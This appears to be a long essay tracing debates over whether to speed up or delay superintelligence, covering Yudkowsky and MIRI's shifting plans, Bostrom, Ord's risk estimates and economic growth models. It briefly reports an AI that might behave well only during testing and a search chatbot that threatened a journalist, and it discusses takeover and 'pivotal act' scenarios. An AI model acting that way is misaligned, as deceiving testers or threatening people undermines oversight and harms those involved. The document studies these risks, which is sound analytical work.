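Some philosophers still think that intelligence makes good behaviour more likely. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts with the difficulty of specifying a goal. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to work out what its goal is. It could not do this by consulting a deeper goal, because that would then be its real goal. Petersen suggests that it would adjust its goals and beliefs to make them coherent with one another.

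A mind that makes plans has to treat the aims of its later selves as its own. But people can copy software, so an AI would find no sharp line between a later self and a descendant. Petersen thinks it would also find no sharp line between itself and the designers whose aims it had inherited, or between those designers and everyone else. An AI that tried to make all these aims cohere would be doing something very like ethics. If its task were to make paperclips, it would make ones that people could use and would not turn people into raw material for them.

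The step from the designers' aims to the AI's own is hard to accept. A woman may know exactly what her great-grandparents wanted for her and feel no need to want it too. Coherence does not rule out cruelty either, as Petersen admits, citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. And a system may acquire its goals without reasoning about them, because developers now train AI by adjusting the numbers in a network until its behaviour improves.

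Petersen claims only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly. Those odds would not justify the plan of 2000. If the other 70% meant disaster, and background risk were 0.2% a year, launching at once would be better than waiting only if safety work reduced the danger by less than 0.06 percentage points a year. Petersen notes that too much caution could also do harm by delaying a friendly superintelligence that might end famine and cancer, but still recommends proceeding very carefully.

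### A new danger to outrun

Nanotechnology still appears in the last chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, on policy. Yudkowsky argued there, as Bostrom did that spring, that people should face AI before nanotechnology because AI could then help with it. But he also gave a reason for hurrying that depended on no technology except computers.

As computers get faster, the people who build an AI need less insight, because they can replace it with computing power. But faster computers don't supply the understanding needed to make an AI friendly. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence required to build an AI as a slowly falling line, with the current AI projects as peaks below it. The first project whose peak the line touches will produce the AI. If that happens early, the builders will be the best researchers in the world, who he thought were the most likely to make it friendly. Later, any good programmer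 might manage it, and eventually somebody might do it by accident.

On the extropian list, Yudkowsky had treated the transition risk as constant over time. In this argument it rises, so haste is better even if the background risk λ is zero. The case for speed now rested on the threat of an AI built by somebody less careful, and no longer depended on the dangers of nanotechnology or war.

Yudkowsky also thought humanity might survive with ten leading AI projects but not with a hundred. Once computing power is abundant, a project that ignores safety has an advantage, and one such project is enough to beat the careful ones. If, for example, each project independently has a 95% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are careful is about 60% with ten projects but only about 0.6% with a hundred.

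The argument about computing power shows that nobody gains by postponing research on friendliness, but people might still gain by postponing AI while that research continues. Yudkowsky thought such a postponement was impossible. He wrote that the "we" in Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies did not exist, and that anyone able to hold back computing worldwide should first get rid of nuclear weapons as a test case. He thought a ban would leave AI to countries and groups that obeyed no rules. Regulation would also fail, in his view, because no court could check whether programmers had built a friendly mind, and politicians would choose rules that sounded strict but did not work.

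Yudkowsky therefore recommended "selective support", choosing the technology one likes and speeding it up. Its practical advantage is that a small group can begin without winning a political majority. In a May 2003 email exchange, Bill Hibbard told him that he had failed to recognise how much the political process would matter for safe AI. By 2008 Yudkowsky had not changed his mind about governments, but he had come to think that many of his hopes for science and private industry had been just as mistaken.

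The first section's formula needs only a small change to cover rivals. Suppose that each year there is a chance ρ (rho) that somebody else launches an unsafe AI, and that this is always fatal. For a careful team, ρ is simply added to the background risk, so launching sooner is better when

λ + ρ > -a'(T) / (1 - a(T)).

In the first section's example, a year of safety work was worth 1.25%, so if ρ is 5%, the careful team should hurry even if every other danger has vanished. This is why the plan could survive after the predictions about nanotechnology failed. Unlike the risk of an asteroid, ρ depends on what people do. A team that publicises its race may raise ρ by bringing in more rivals, while a treaty might lower it.

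### "Someone" is us

After 2002 Yudkowsky no longer wanted to begin programming at once. He compared doing so to walking over ground that might be mined, and decided that he should have said, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." In 2003 the institute cancelled Flare, a programming language it had been developing to help build a superhuman AI. The institute still intended to build the AI itself once it knew how. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky explained why: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

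In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for the AI called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The programmers would not have to write down their own morality, but one AI would still act for everybody, and the programmers would have to get the procedure right the first time.

The institute also looked for people and money. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that it needed extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. He eventually wrote it as a long series of blog posts, including the 2008 autobiography. The posts became the starting material for LessWrong, a discussion website where the institute found many of its visiting researchers. The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000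 of donations that winter. In 2006 it held its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University.

For a while the institute even supported an attempt to build general AI. Goertzel became its director of research in 2007, and a grant from the institute helped start his OpenCog project the next year. He was much less worried about AI than Yudkowsky was, and left the post in 2010 after the institute lost interest in OpenCog.

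The mission's official wording changed more slowly than Yudkowsky's opinions, as the tax forms quoted by Timelines show. From 2007 the purpose was to develop a "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI. From 2010 it was to develop the theory of such an AI and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology. In 2013 it changed to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, only "as necessary", build such an intelligence. That April its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced that MIRI would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

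### An AI for one task

An AI that looks after humanity forever needs an almost perfect understanding of what people value. During the next few years, people at MIRI increasingly discussed a more limited machine, which they called a task AI. It would perform a "pivotal act", one large job that ended the period of danger, and then leave people to decide the rest at leisure. The act might be to copy researchers' minds into computers and run them at high speed, or to prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence. One person who knew the group later dated the change to around 2016, but was not confident.

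Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled discussions there about using an AI to melt all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. She once suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars instead, and her colleagues replied that it had to be something much bigger.

This rescue premise is narrower than Yudkowsky's in 2000, because the AI has only to bring ρ close to zero for long enough, not cure disease or govern the Solar System. It resembles Goertzel's AI Nanny, but it would not have to watch over the world for two centuries. The smaller job should require less knowledge of human values, though the AI must still be very powerful, and its makers must still control it on the first attempt. A task AI also does what its operators tell it, which makes the operators a danger. Yudkowsky warned when he described the idea that such an AI might tempt them in ways that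 an independent AI would not.

In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research that involved much more engineering and kept most of the results secret. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, wrote that the effort had "largely failed" and that MIRI was looking for other plans.

### From building to halting

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. Its first aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from reckless or malicious users. If governments would not agree, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

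MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. Most of MIRI's researchers now expected human-level AI in less than ten years. The leaders were also surprised by how seriously the public took the danger. An article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a meeting in the US Senate by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI would lead to disaster.

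The new position rests on similar reasoning to the old one, although it looks like the opposite. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had criticised people who would rather take a 5% chance of avoiding all danger, with a 90% risk if they failed, than accept a 20% risk. The first choice carries a total risk of 85.5%. With those numbers, trying to stop AI is the better choice only if it has more than a 78% chance of success. But if building AI as carefully as possible also carries a 90% risk, any chance of success makes trying to stop it the better choice. MIRI's leaders thought that their policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan they knew of was even less likely to succeed.

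The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on how hard the technical problem is, and not everyone close to MIRI was so pessimistic. In a comment on the announcement, one reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed they didn't need it, and the reader thought progress on AI safety might come just as suddenly. Even if the reader was right, a halt would give researchers more time to find new approaches, so the argument is a stronger objection to moving money and staff from research to policy. One MIRI staff member made a similar objection, arguing that research was what the organisation could do best in the long run.

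MIRI's leaders wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence, and they still thought that a safe one could reduce other existential risks. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to make people more intelligent first, perhaps by uploading human minds, and then have those people work out how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky had dismissed uploading in 1999 because he expected it to arrive too late, but a halt would allow time for it. He kept two of his five original premises, the rescue premise and the value premise, but he now wanted AI to come last.

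MIRI has since taken this case to a wider public. In 2025 it published *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Was the race a mistake from the start?

MIRI's leaders usually say they changed their plan because making AI safe turned out to be very hard, which suggests that the old plan was reasonable when they made it. In December 2025 the programmer Wei Dai disputed that it was reasonable in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He thought the plan would have been bad even if the technical problem had been easy. Dai had argued against it since 2004, when he suggested that the institute publicise the dangers of unsafe AI and study ways to make people more intelligent.

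Dai's main objection was that a small team working fast and in secret could never be confident it had found every fatal flaw. A cautious team would therefore never launch, making the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless. He compared this with cryptography, where systems with published proofs of security have failed years later because the proofs relied on a false assumption, even though thousands of people had been able to check them and the problem was much simpler.

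The team would also have had to build into the AI its own disputed answers to questions in moral philosophy. If the team succeeded, a few people would at some point have held power over the whole world, and most of the world would never have agreed to that. Finally, Dai argued that the plan encouraged others to join the race, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and made it harder for calls for a pause to get attention. Shane Legg first heard the idea of human-level AI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to Thiel.

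Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued the other side, partly as devil's advocate. He distinguished the plan to build a Friendly AI from the talks and introductions that spread the idea of superintelligence. He doubted that anyone founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, since its founders probably expected MIRI to build nothing powerful. The publicity may well have made AI arrive sooner, but it also created the field of AI safety, and Dai himself had asked for more publicity in 2004.

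That is a fair answer about DeepMind's motives, but the order premise is still doubtful. The institute wanted safe AI to come before unsafe AI, and any talk that recruited people to work on safe AI could also lead others to work on unsafe AI. In the earlier example with ten projects, adding two more reduces the chance that all of them are careful from 60% to 54%.

Byrnes accepted that Dai's other objections described real evils, but he thought they were unavoidable. He argued that somebody would eventually build superintelligence, and that a large international project would also use questionable philosophy, miss hidden flaws and put a few people in a position to seize power. He had always understood the case for the plan to be that it was very bad but every alternative was worse. Yudkowsky had defended haste the same way on the extropian list.

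Dai preferred to use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, and to delay AI until they had grown up. Byrnes replied that most living geniuses do not work on AI safety, and that those who work on AI have probably done more to advance dangerous AI than to make AI safe. More geniuses would speed up both kinds of work and bring the same outcome sooner. This is a strong objection to producing geniuses without delaying AI. But if people could arrange the delay, it would provide much of the benefit even without the extra geniuses.

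Others questioned whether MIRI had ever had such a plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He remembered them mostly trying to solve the technical problem, build a research field and help important decision-makers think clearly. He objected to Dai's original wording, which described MIRI as building an AI "to take over the world", and Dai changed it to "world-altering". The video and the early tax forms support Dai's account of the first decade. The evidence for later years is mixed, and the secrecy of the research after 2017 makes the question hard to settle.

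Habryka also recalled the researcher Carl Shulman's old prediction that a small, careful team would be able to abandon a design it could not show to be safe. MIRI did abandon its research programme in 2020, which counts against the charge of recklessness, but it did so because the research was not working. Nobody knows what it would have done with a design that seemed to work but had a flaw its members could not see. Dai thought it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen so far short, because MIRI might well have destroyed the world if they had almost worked.

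Another participant, who had entered the field through Yudkowsky's writing, defended a more cautious version, arguing that nobody should build human-level AI, but that if somebody was going to do it anyway, it might be right for a group with a method that works to do it first. People at several AI companies have since justified their work in much the same way. Dai rejected even this version, because people tend to believe that they are careful and everyone else is reckless.

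## Superintelligence (2014) and the estimates that followed

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines might surpass people and whether people could keep control of them. In its fourteenth chapter he returned to the question of how soon to develop superintelligence, which he had answered in 2003 with "with great care, as soon as possible". He still wanted it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. But he now leaned towards a later date, at least for the sake of humanity's long-term survival, because he expected the extra time to make its arrival safer.

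### Parapets and minefields

Scientists often say that cutting funding for dangerous research is futile because somebody else will do the work anyway. Bostrom pointed out that they almost never say this when a government offers to increase their funding, although the same reasoning would apply. He also thought the objection was wrong, because even if people eventually build everything they can, it matters when they build it, who does so and under what conditions. This supports part of the order premise, because it means that people can change when AI arrives, but it supports the case for slowing AI down just as much.

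Bostrom called background risk "state risk" and compared it to a soldier raising his head above a parapet. The longer he keeps it there, the more likely a sniper is to hit him. Bostrom called transition risk "step risk" and compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He counted asteroids as a state risk, and also nuclear war for as long as rival countries answer to no higher authority. He thought the arrival of superintelligence might be a step risk. The danger would depend on how well people had prepared, and perhaps hardly at all on whether the final jump took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

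If superintelligence arrives early, state risks fall, but there is less time for the preparation that makes the dangerous steps safer. Bostrom imagined a lever that speeds up the large changes in technology and politics while daily life goes on at its usual pace. He would pull it if state risks were high and a much safer era lay ahead. But he thought state risks were fairly low. If technology stayed as it was in 2014, an existential catastrophe within the next decade seemed to him very unlikely. A ten-year delay at that stage would therefore do little harm, and it might do a lot of good if people spent it preparing. He concluded that speed matters mainly because it affects how ready humanity is for the dangerous steps.

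### What became of the 2002 asymmetry

Bostrom repeated, almost unchanged, his older argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He added that the argument could justify hurrying even if superintelligence were the most dangerous technology.

He then named the assumption behind it, that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever people build it. In the notation used above for the 2002 argument, this means s = s′. Bostrom now had several reasons to expect s′ to be lower. Researchers had only recently recognised the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and most of the best ideas were less than about ten years old, with several having appeared while he was writing the book. He thought progress might continue for a century if the problem proved very hard. Countries might also learn to cooperate better in the meantime, and the public might become more sensible,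 though he left readers to decide how much to hope for from that.

Bostrom also distinguished when superintelligence arrives from whether it arrives before other dangerous technologies, which the 2002 paper had not done. If asteroids and similar hazards are rare, the date may matter little as long as superintelligence comes first.

Years are only a rough measure of preparation, however. Bostrom imagined a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Nations might need decades of experience to stop fighting, and cleverer people might not learn this much faster. Controlling a superintelligence seemed different to him, because nobody can practise on a real intelligence explosion. It calls for theory and foresight, so the amount of good thinking matters more than the number of years. He therefore tentatively favoured raising human intelligence,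 even though it would also bring AI sooner. If brighter researchers did fifty years of safety work in twenty-five, humanity would spend half as long exposed to other dangers.

Bostrom judged faster computer hardware probably harmful. It shortens the time for preparation and, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2001, lets people build an AI with less understanding. It also creates an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that could make the final jump to superintelligence more sudden. He would have changed his mind if the other existential risks had been very high.

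Bostrom had also become more skeptical of uploading. In 2002 he had allowed that people who trusted uploaded minds might want nanotechnology before AI. In *Superintelligence* he stressed that uploading would still leave a second transition, from uploads to AI, and that research on copying brains might instead produce an AI that imitates the brain without having human motives.

A simple model in the same chapter describes teams racing to build the first AI. Each team's performance is its ability minus the effort it puts into precautions, and the best performer wins. If all the teams are equally able, the one that puts the least effort into safety wins, and in equilibrium no team puts in any. The danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's progress, and it falls as differences in ability matter more. So anyone who publicly urges speed may make AI's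 arrival more dangerous by attracting new teams.

Bostrom also examined an argument that Drexler had made about nanotechnology. The argument was that people will prepare seriously for a dangerous technology only when a large research effort is under way. On this reasoning, starting at once gives people the most time for serious preparation, because an earlier effort has more primitive tools and takes longer to succeed. Bostrom was wary of arguments that rely on provoking other people into acting sensibly. Even if it is right, this argument supports starting early and finishing late, rather than getting superintelligence soon.

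Bostrom thought the case for speed was much stronger from the point of view of people already alive, nearly all of whom will otherwise die within a century. He took up that argument at length in 2026.

In 2015, Bostrom told Open Philanthropy that faster progress towards nanotechnology would probably raise existential risk (*A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom*, 2015). He also said that adding a hundred talented people to AI development and a hundred to AI safety would be good on balance, even if speeding up AI was harmful in itself, because the safety field was so much smaller. To illustrate with invented numbers, a hundred recruits would triple a safety field of fifty people but add only 1% to a development field of ten thousand.

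### Would a delay hold up the solution too?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar read the book as a call for delay. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) argued that delaying AI would defeat its own purpose, because the solution to the control problem would come from progress in AI and so would be delayed too. He compared the problem with making better car batteries. Nobody yet knew how to build the batteries of the future, but designers only had to continue the kind of work they were already doing, so a city could reasonably plan its charging stations around the improvement. He contrasted this with building cages for live tyrannosaurs in the hope that somebody will invent time travel, which would be foolish.

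Agar expected machines to become capable of independent action gradually. Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but could not plan a trip there. Agar reasoned that the first machines with goals of their own would be clumsy at pursuing them. People would notice a bad goal and correct it long before the machine could do much harm, just as an engineer can repair a cleaning robot that has started ramming people. He therefore expected humanity to get many chances, rather than the single chance Bostrom feared.

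If Agar is right, the transition risk falls with each new generation of AI, not with time. People would then learn nothing by waiting between generations, so even a small background risk would be a reason to hurry. This defends the arrival premise better than Yudkowsky's early belief that the danger was fixed by the nature of minds.

But people need time to study a clumsy machine and learn from it. If researchers need two years to understand the failures of one generation and a new one arrives every year, they fall further behind with each release. Slower progress would let them study the same machines and learn more from each. Agar therefore has a good argument against stopping AI research altogether, but not against slowing it down. An AI is also much harder to judge than a battery. A test drive reveals a car's range, but an AI that understands what its testers want may behave well only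 during the test.

Something like Agar's clumsy machine appeared in 2023, when Microsoft released a search chatbot that threatened a journalist over a critical article. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord recalled that Microsoft curbed such behaviour. That counts in Agar's favour, but the same release set off a race between some of the largest companies on Earth. In an interview in July 2026, Ord said that if AI sped up its own development, five years of progress might happen in one, and people would miss the smaller failures that would otherwise have led to regulation or better safety work.

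### Ord's odds

Bostrom's chapter contains hardly any probabilities for the dangers that AI was supposed to remove. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guess at the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Danger | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human interests | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
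| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |

Nanotechnology, which Bostrom had put at the top of his list in 2002, is now grouped under "other man-made dangers" with lasting dystopias, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Together they have a chance of 1 in 50.

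The dangers other than AI add up to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year. With that figure in the survival formula, and Ord's 10% as the transition risk, waiting a year is worthwhile if safety work in that year lowers the transition risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points, which is less than a hundredth of it. Ord's 10% allows for the chance that nobody builds such an AI this century. He has put the danger at about 1 in 5 if somebody does, and using that figure lowers the break-even point slightly, to 0.07 points.

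Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate implies a rate of 7.5% a year, more than eighty times Ord's. At that rate, and with the same 10% risk from AI, a year of safety work would have to cut the AI risk by 6.75 percentage points to justify the delay. The case for haste became much weaker over those two decades because the people making estimates came to expect far less danger from sources other than AI.

How long people should wait depends on how quickly safety work reduces AI risk. The table rests on three assumptions: the risk starts at 10%, each year of work removes a fixed share of what remains, and superintelligence ends all other dangers.

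| Share of remaining AI risk removed each year | Best wait | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 90% |
| 1% | 19 years | 90.2% |
| 2% | 42 years | 92.1% |
| 5% | 35 years | 95.2% |
| 10% | 24 years | 97.0% |

As research gets faster, the best wait gets longer and then shorter, because very slow research is not worth waiting for and very fast research is soon finished. At 1% a year, nineteen years of waiting would improve humanity's chances by only about a fifth of a percentage point, so choosing the wrong date would do little harm.

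These results depend on Ord's rough estimates. He wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), thought even that range was surprisingly narrow for such a subject. If all the other dangers were three times as large and the AI risk a third as large, safety work would have to remove about 8% of the remaining AI risk each year to justify waiting. Speeding up AI could therefore be right, but only if both errors occurred and safety research was slower than that.

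MichaelA was also surprised by how high Ord rated the "unforeseen" and "other" dangers, which together make up well over half of the 9%. This matters for the rescue premise because it is hard to know whether superintelligence would protect people from a danger nobody has foreseen, and superintelligence could make a lasting dystopia easier to impose. If AI helped with none of the dangers in these two groups, speeding it up would save people from a risk of only about 0.04% a year.

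MichaelA also found it unclear which disasters count toward the AI estimate. An AI that escapes control at its launch is a transition risk. The danger of people misusing a perfectly obedient AI lasts as long as such systems exist, so building them sooner would only start it earlier.

The Effective Altruism Forum entry *State vs. step risk* concludes from such estimates that most of the danger probably lies in transitions. Natural risks tend to be state risks, while man-made risks tend to be step risks and are far larger. This conclusion favours preparation, but not all man-made risks fit the step category so neatly. Once the tools for engineering a pandemic are widespread, the danger of one also grows with every year, and engineered pandemics make up more than a third of Ord's total outside AI.

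### Ord's revisions

By the 2024 talk, Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen. The world was no longer heading for the worst emissions scenario, and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5 to 4.5 degrees down to 2.5 to 4 degrees. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last big arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and the foundation that had provided about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.

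He saw both good and bad signs on pandemics. Covid exposed weak institutions, and governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, but several vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. He also found the signs on AI mixed. Language models had at least been trained on a lot of writing about human values, and governments had begun to pay attention, but companies were competing harder.

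Ord gave no new numbers and said that none of the old ones had changed very much. The change in nuclear risk makes little difference to the case for speeding up AI, because even if that risk had tripled, the background rate would rise only from 0.090% to 0.092% a year.

In July 2026 Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a hundred years away. His estimates are the ones most often used to measure the danger of waiting, but he wanted a moratorium on superintelligence, to be lifted only if society found a compelling reason. He observed that even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, and he did not think Silicon Valley had the right to take that risk for everyone else.

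### Growth as a way through

Economists have made a more general case for speed, in which technology as a whole both creates the danger and ends it. Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, at first worked alone on a model of this idea. Readers were discussing a draft by November 2019, and Trammell joined him after a further version in 2020. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), even in the early version growth could make each year more dangerous until people were rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

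In the simplest version, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Call it δ(A) at level A, and let v be the speed of progress. Civilisation spends a time of dA/v on each small step, so the total risk it meets on the way is

X = ∫ δ(A)/v dA,

and its chance of surviving forever is exp(-X). If people would face a risk of 0.5% a year for forty years before reaching safety, X is 0.2 and the chance of survival is about 82%. If progress is twice as fast, they face it for twenty years and the chance rises to about 90%.

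Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that X must be either finite or infinite. If the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero fast enough for X to be finite, going faster reduces X. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary burst of speed doesn't worsen the final odds. Stopping for good is fatal in both cases, because a constant risk continues forever. They imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would then live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

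None of this explains why the yearly risk should ever fall, so they add a government that can trade some consumption for safety. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and the future they are protecting is worth more. The yearly risk can then rise at first and fall later, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and pollution has followed it in some countries. Faster growth brings the safe period closer. It can also make people more careful today, because expecting a better future gives them a stronger reason to protect it.

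The model has attracted readers outside economics. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) summarizes it as "growth builds its own seatbelts" and keeps the model's condition that governments respond rationally. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay subtitled "the solution to AI risk", uses it as a reason to develop AI faster.

That use goes well beyond the result, which applies only when everything that affects risk speeds up by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the yearly risk is technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls with calendar time as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is 2 and civilisation has about a 14% chance of lasting forever. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5 and the safety factor is unchanged, the total risk is infinite and the chance is zero. Speeding up AI while treaties, laws and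 safety research continue at their usual pace is much like the second case.

The result also changes if danger comes from making an advance instead of living with it. In that version, the yearly risk is v^ζ × f(A), where ζ (zeta) measures how much more dangerous it is to make discoveries quickly. The total becomes

X = ∫ v^(ζ-1) f(A) dA.

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk. Each discovery is like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, equally dangerous whether it comes sooner or later. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. A value above 1 seems likely for AI because faster development leaves less time to test each system before the next one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that even then, good policy can sometimes make faster growth reduce the total risk, because people who expect it take more care, but they regard the overall effect as ambiguous.

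One reader, in the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thought the argument would fail if the peak of danger was high enough, as it might be with human-level AI. In the basic model, however, a higher peak is a stronger reason to get past it quickly. The objection works if people can lower the peak before they reach it, and the reader suggested doing so by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth.

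Other critics doubted that wealth makes a civilisation safer. Harris (2023) reports in *Summary* that Thorstad objected to the 2020 draft, arguing that the main dangers come from technology rather than consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model avoids this problem because its risk depends directly on technology. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of the early draft raised a harder problem, which is that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest and may keep doing so however rich they become. The model's government protects one civilisation from its own inventions, whereas real governments also try to protect themselves from each other.

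*The Economics of p(doom)* shows how much depends on spending on safety. In one of its scenarios, AI speeds up growth, the risk of extinction rises with consumption, and nobody does anything to reduce that risk. If people's desire for extra consumption fades quickly as they grow rich, a planner would essentially never choose to have such AI, however much growth it brought. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the same fading desire saves civilisation, because people spend the money on safety instead.

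In the 2020 draft, Aschenbrenner warned that nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe if danger grows too quickly with the size of the economy and research becomes less productive too soon. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good reason not to stop all progress. But growth above the safest rate adds risk, so anyone who wants to go faster has to show that the world is still below that rate.

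### When AI adds to the danger first

Nobody has built the superintelligence that is supposed to remove other dangers, but existing AI is already changing those dangers. Ord thinks biology is probably the science that AI has helped most. Biologists had worked out about 50,000 protein structures when he wrote his book, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted 200 million. These predictions don't by themselves make anyone safer or less safe, but faster progress in biology could bring new dangers sooner and leave less time to respond. Language models worried him more directly. Very few people want to cause a deadly pandemic, but if AI helps many more people learn how, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to.

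In the 2025 survey described in the first section, biosecurity experts roughly estimated the effect as a fivefold rise in the yearly chance of a serious man-made epidemic, or a rise of only about a third in a similar case with safeguards.

Several of the best defences do not need a superintelligence. Ord was enthusiastic about machines that read all the genetic material in a sample from a patient, a sewer or an airport, which could detect an unknown germ before anyone recognises the disease. He also favoured cleaning indoor air with filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Such work helps defenders without giving attackers much, unlike research on dangerous viruses. AI could speed up some of it, but each success reduces the need for a superintelligence.

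An AI that can find flaws in software helps both the company that wants to repair them and the thief who wants to exploit them. The company has to write a repair and get its customers to install it, while the thief needs only one machine that hasn't been updated. Over a longer period, the defenders may have the advantage because they can search their own code before releasing it. The likely result is a dangerous period followed by a safer one, and the rescue premise describes only the later period.

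War may follow the same pattern for a different reason. In 2026 Ord argued that if the United States came close to a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong incentive to attack first. Yudkowsky had made almost the same argument about nanotechnology in 1999, but he had proposed AI as a way to prevent such a war, whereas in Ord's argument the approach of AI creates the danger.

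AI may also make other inventions arrive closer together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of progress in a decade, with many new challenges arriving at once. If all the danger that Ord expected from sources other than AI in a century fell within ten years, the background risk would be about 0.9% a year.

The next table puts these possibilities into the survival formula, again with an AI risk of 10%. In the rows about disease, only Ord's figure for engineered pandemics changes. This uses the survey's results for something they didn't measure, since the experts were estimating the risk of epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, not the risk of civilisation ending.

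| Situation | Background risk a year | Yearly fall in AI risk that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's 2020 estimates | 0.09% | 0.08 points |
| AI makes engineered pandemics five times as likely | 0.22% | 0.20 points |
| Safeguards limit that increase to a third | 0.10% | 0.09 points |
| A century of danger falls in one decade | 0.9% | 0.81 points |

At first sight, the higher rates support hurrying. But if AI itself causes the increase, bringing AI forward brings the increase forward too. Let λ₀ be the background risk before AI makes matters worse, λ₁ the higher rate afterwards, T₀ the number of years until the change and D the number of years from the change to superintelligence. The chance of coming through is

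exp(-λ₀T₀ - λ₁D) × (1 - a),

where a is the transition risk. Moving the whole timetable forward by a year shortens T₀ and leaves D as it was. Humanity avoids one year at the low rate and still has to live through every year at the high one. The gain from haste is λ₀, even if λ₁ is enormous. Only someone who can shorten the gap between dangerous AI and protective AI gains λ₁, and that means rushing the last stage of development, when mistakes are likely to be most serious.

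The formula also implies that a pause does less harm if it comes before AI makes pandemics easier to cause. With the figures in the table, a ten-year pause reduces humanity's prospects by about 0.9% before that point and by about 2.2% after it. The later pause could still be better if researchers learn much more from the stronger systems, as Agar would expect. If the experts in the 2025 survey were right about where the danger increases, AI passed that point in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists. Safeguards could bring the loss from a ten-year pause back down to about 1%.

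## AI companies and the debate over a pause, 2015–2026

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. That December Altman, Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI.

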